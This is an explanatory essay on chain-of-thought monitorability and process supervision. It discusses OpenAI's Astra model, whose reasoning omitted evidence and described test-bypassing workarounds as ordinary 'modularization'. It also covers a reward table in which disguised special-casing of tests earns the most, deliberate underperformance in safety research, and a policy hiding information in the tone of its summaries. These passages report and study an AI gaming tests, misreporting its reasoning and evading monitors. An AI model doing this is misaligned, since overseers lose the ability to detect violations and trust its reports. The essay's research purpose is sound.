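Before Astra, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". But when it released Astra, it reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra was also better at controlling its chain of thought. It scored 60.9 percent on this ability, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the trade publication Forkast.

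Most of the decline in monitorability came from shorter reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra more often wrote little or nothing before acting, and that what it did write often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needs. In several tests, the gap in monitorability mostly disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of similar length.

Length didn't explain everything. On health questions designed to test the influence of a patient's opinion, the researchers' intervention shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. On impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a workaround as normal code modularization, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more explicit about bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't think Astra's wording is necessarily deliberate, but a judge that reads only the reasoning would probably accept "modularization" more often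 than an admission of bypassing a constraint.

OpenAI is fairly confident that grading put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning. If that is right, reasoning can become less informative even when developers don't grade it, and the decline in Astra's reasoning isn't evidence for the objection or for how much grading adds to the problem.

The model's architecture is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design in which part of the reasoning isn't expressed in natural language. This is close to the internal computation that Uesato and colleagues had contrasted with written steps. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited their use of the design and that The Information, which first reported it, had caused undue alarm. In the system card, OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't account for the change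 in controllability, but controllability is only one factor in monitoring.

OpenAI found that the increase in controllability correlated with an increase in what Astra could do without written reasoning. The UK institute's results suggest that the length of the tasks Astra can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. A model that doesn't need to write something down can omit it without performing worse, so omissions should become more common as models improve. This prediction is based on a correlation, and OpenAI is still investigating the cause.

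The same findings suggest that Astra's ability to evade monitors may be mostly limited to tasks it can do with little or no written reasoning. In OpenAI's tests, longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and the researchers found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside unrelated text. Most of the evidence of evasion also comes from tests in which researchers told Astra to evade monitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) still treats monitoring as one of several layers of protection, and the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

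### Paying for acceptable steps and paying for useful ones

Zhang and colleagues compared human, judge and rollout labels by how well the resulting PRMs found errors and chose answers. To learn how the labels affect monitoring, researchers would have to train the same policy with each kind of label and measure how much a monitor could detect from its reasoning. Without that experiment, they have to infer the likely differences from what each label rewards.

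Human and judge labels reward steps that look acceptable to the grader, while rollout labels reward steps that help the completer succeed. The hypothetical repair of the date function shows how these pressures can combine. Suppose a judge reads the agent's plan but not its code. The agent can plan a general repair, openly plan to special-case the tests, or plan the same special-casing but describe it as "handling known dates". For each plan, the table gives invented figures for how often rollouts pass the tests and how often the judge accepts the plan.

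| Plan | Rollout label | Judge's acceptance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| General repair | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.55 |
| Special-casing, described openly | 0.95 | 0.10 | 1.05 |
| Special-casing, described as "handling known dates" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.75 |

When the rollout label is the only reward, special-casing earns the most, and disguising it adds nothing. When the judge's score is the only reward, the general repair earns the most. If developers add the two rewards together, disguised special-casing earns the most, because the judge's score removes the incentive to special-case openly but not the advantage of passing the tests.

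This combination is realistic because, in the PURE experiments, rewards for verified answers helped stop policies from exploiting a PRM. On tasks where a bad step helps get a good result, those same rewards could also encourage the policy to disguise that step. The pressure to disguise steps depends on how much of the agent's work the grader can check. A grader that also read the code, for example, could reject special-casing however the agent described it.

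Rollout labels may therefore do less damage to the evidence. An agent isn't penalized for writing that it will return the expected values, as long as the completer passes the tests just as often. But it also isn't penalized for writing in a way people can't follow, because the text only has to help the completer.

The loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues supports this concern. The policy encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries, where an ordinary reader could easily miss it, even though each summary was rewarded for its usefulness to a frozen model. But the summaries were inputs to a decision, so the experiment doesn't show how often the same problem would arise in private reasoning.

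Rollout labels also give little reward for steps the completer doesn't need. If the completer solves a problem 98 percent of the time from the start, the advantages for a whole correct solution add up to only 0.02, however many steps the policy writes. Any pressure to be brief could then remove the steps a monitor would have read. Human and judge labels can preserve these steps by rewarding each one. But if the model didn't need them, they may be an explanation written for the grader rather than a record of how it reached the answer.

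### Grading only the delivered answer

Developers can avoid part of the conflict by grading one text and monitoring another. In the DeepMind and OpenAI studies, the chain of thought was also the solution that people read. Newer reasoning models write a long chain of thought and then a separate answer, which may contain its own steps. Developers can apply process supervision to those steps and monitor the chain of thought without grading it.

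Rewarding the written steps works best when the steps are valuable in themselves, because the labels then improve something people use. A valid proof remains valid however the model found it, and a student needs a correct explanation even if the model reached the result some other way. Uesato and colleagues also mention question answering, where readers can't easily rely on a correct answer without seeing its sources.

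The division works less well when oversight depends on motive. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deliberately underperforms in safety research. A monitor that sees only the work would struggle to tell this from a lack of ability. Even a delivered explanation in which every step is correct wouldn't show whether the model tried to do worse. Process supervision of the answer would leave evidence of motive intact but wouldn't supervise the reasoning behind the choice to underperform.

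Private reasoning might not stay informative either. The same network writes both the answer and the private reasoning, so training that changes how it describes its work in the answer could also change how it does so in private. This spillover is plausible, but OpenAI has not identified it as the cause of Astra's shorter reasoning.

Astra provides some evidence that a model's reasoning and final answers can change in different directions. In the health questions about a patient's opinion, its final answers acknowledged the influence of the intervention more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, while its reasoning became less informative. Its answers were also more forthcoming in one other test. Across all the tests, however, monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra, so the more open answers didn't make up for the less informative reasoning.

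### Training solutions to be easy to check

Another option is to train models directly to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried this on grade-school math in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in either a helpful or a sneaky role. It gets the highest reward for convincing the verifier with a correct solution in the helpful role, or an incorrect one in the sneaky role. The verifier then learns from both kinds of solution, and the process repeats.

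Prover-verifier training differs from ordinary training against a judge because it includes a sneaky prover, which is trained to find mistakes the verifier misses. The researchers know the correct answers, so they can use each missed mistake to improve the verifier. A policy that exploits a fixed judge also finds such mistakes, but they aren't used to improve the judge.

Kirchner and colleagues had people check solutions under time pressure. As training progressed, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's. When the researchers trained a prover only for correctness, its solutions became harder to check, but they were correct more often than the checkable solutions. The researchers call this loss of accuracy in the checkable solutions a legibility tax, in contrast to the negative alignment tax that OpenAI reported in 2023.

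DeepSeek's 2025 proof system, which also trains a generator against an improving verifier, suggests the general approach can work well beyond grade-school math. But Shao and colleagues didn't use a sneaky prover, and the experts who graded the final proofs assessed only whether they were correct, not whether training had made them quicker or easier to check.

A solution can also be easy to check without being a faithful record of how the prover found it. A prover could find an answer by one method and present a clean derivation by another. This is harmless for a math problem, since the derivation can be checked on its own merits. But if an agent has a reason to hide its plan, an easily checked account of a different plan would be misleading. Kirchner and colleagues also relied on known answers to train the verifier, so their method doesn't extend supervision to problems whose results nobody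 can check.

OpenAI is still looking for training methods that make models easier to monitor without rewarding concealment. It is also investigating monitors that examine the network's activations, which would depend less on what the model writes. The company acknowledges that it is uncertain whether these efforts will preserve its confidence in monitoring as models become more capable.

### Human labels create the same conflict

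Replacing the judge with a person wouldn't remove the pressure for acceptable-looking steps. In the date function example, the acceptance rates in the middle column could just as well come from human reviewers who read only the plan. If they accepted "handling known dates" more often than an open admission, their labels would also reward the disguise. Careful reviewers and careful judges would both accept it less often.

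The objection therefore applies to the original case for process supervision as well as the case for automating it. A policy could write only steps that people endorse and still leave out the consideration that determined its action, which would make the steps less useful for finding out what the system was doing.

The legibility claim needs a similar revision. Rewarding steps that people approve of can make the steps easier to follow, but it can also make the model less likely to write the sentences that would have alarmed a reader.

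This matters little for a proof that experts can check line by line, but much more for an agent whose actions have several possible explanations, because developers may need its reasoning to tell a mistake from a deliberate violation. If they have already trained the agent on people's approval of that reasoning, finding nothing suspicious in it is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.
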